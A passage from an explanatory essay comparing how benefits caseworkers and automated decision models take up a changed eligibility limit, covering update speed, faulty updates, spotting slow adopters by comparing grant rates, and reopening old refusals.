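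People adapt little faster than models when the agency has to change its forms and systems first. If a new law counts savings, neither caseworkers nor the model can apply it until the office has redesigned its application form. Someone has to approve the new form, rewrite the manual and change the database. The CCGs that left trimethoprim at the top of their formularies had only to edit a document, with no model to retrain, but nobody made the edit a priority.

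People also adapt to a new rule one at a time. This can help before the model is updated, because a claimant may reach a caseworker who already applies the new limit. After the update, the model has the advantage because it applies the new rule to every claim at once, while some caseworkers may still be using the old limit a year later. However, a faulty update reaches everyone just as quickly, and hospitals or agencies that install their own copies of a model may update them months apart.

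Because people adapt at different speeds, comparing them can reveal who is slow. Walker and colleagues suggest using their method to identify practices that respond late, so that they can get help. A benefits office could similarly compare how often each caseworker grants claims from people earning between 1,500 and 1,800. If one grants nearly all of them and another almost none, the second is probably still applying the old limit.

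Reopening old decisions is harder when people made them. If a model made them, the office knows when it was corrected and can review every refusal in the affected band from the start of the law until that date. Caseworkers begin applying the new limit at different times, so the office would have to work out when each of them did so or go through all of their refusals.
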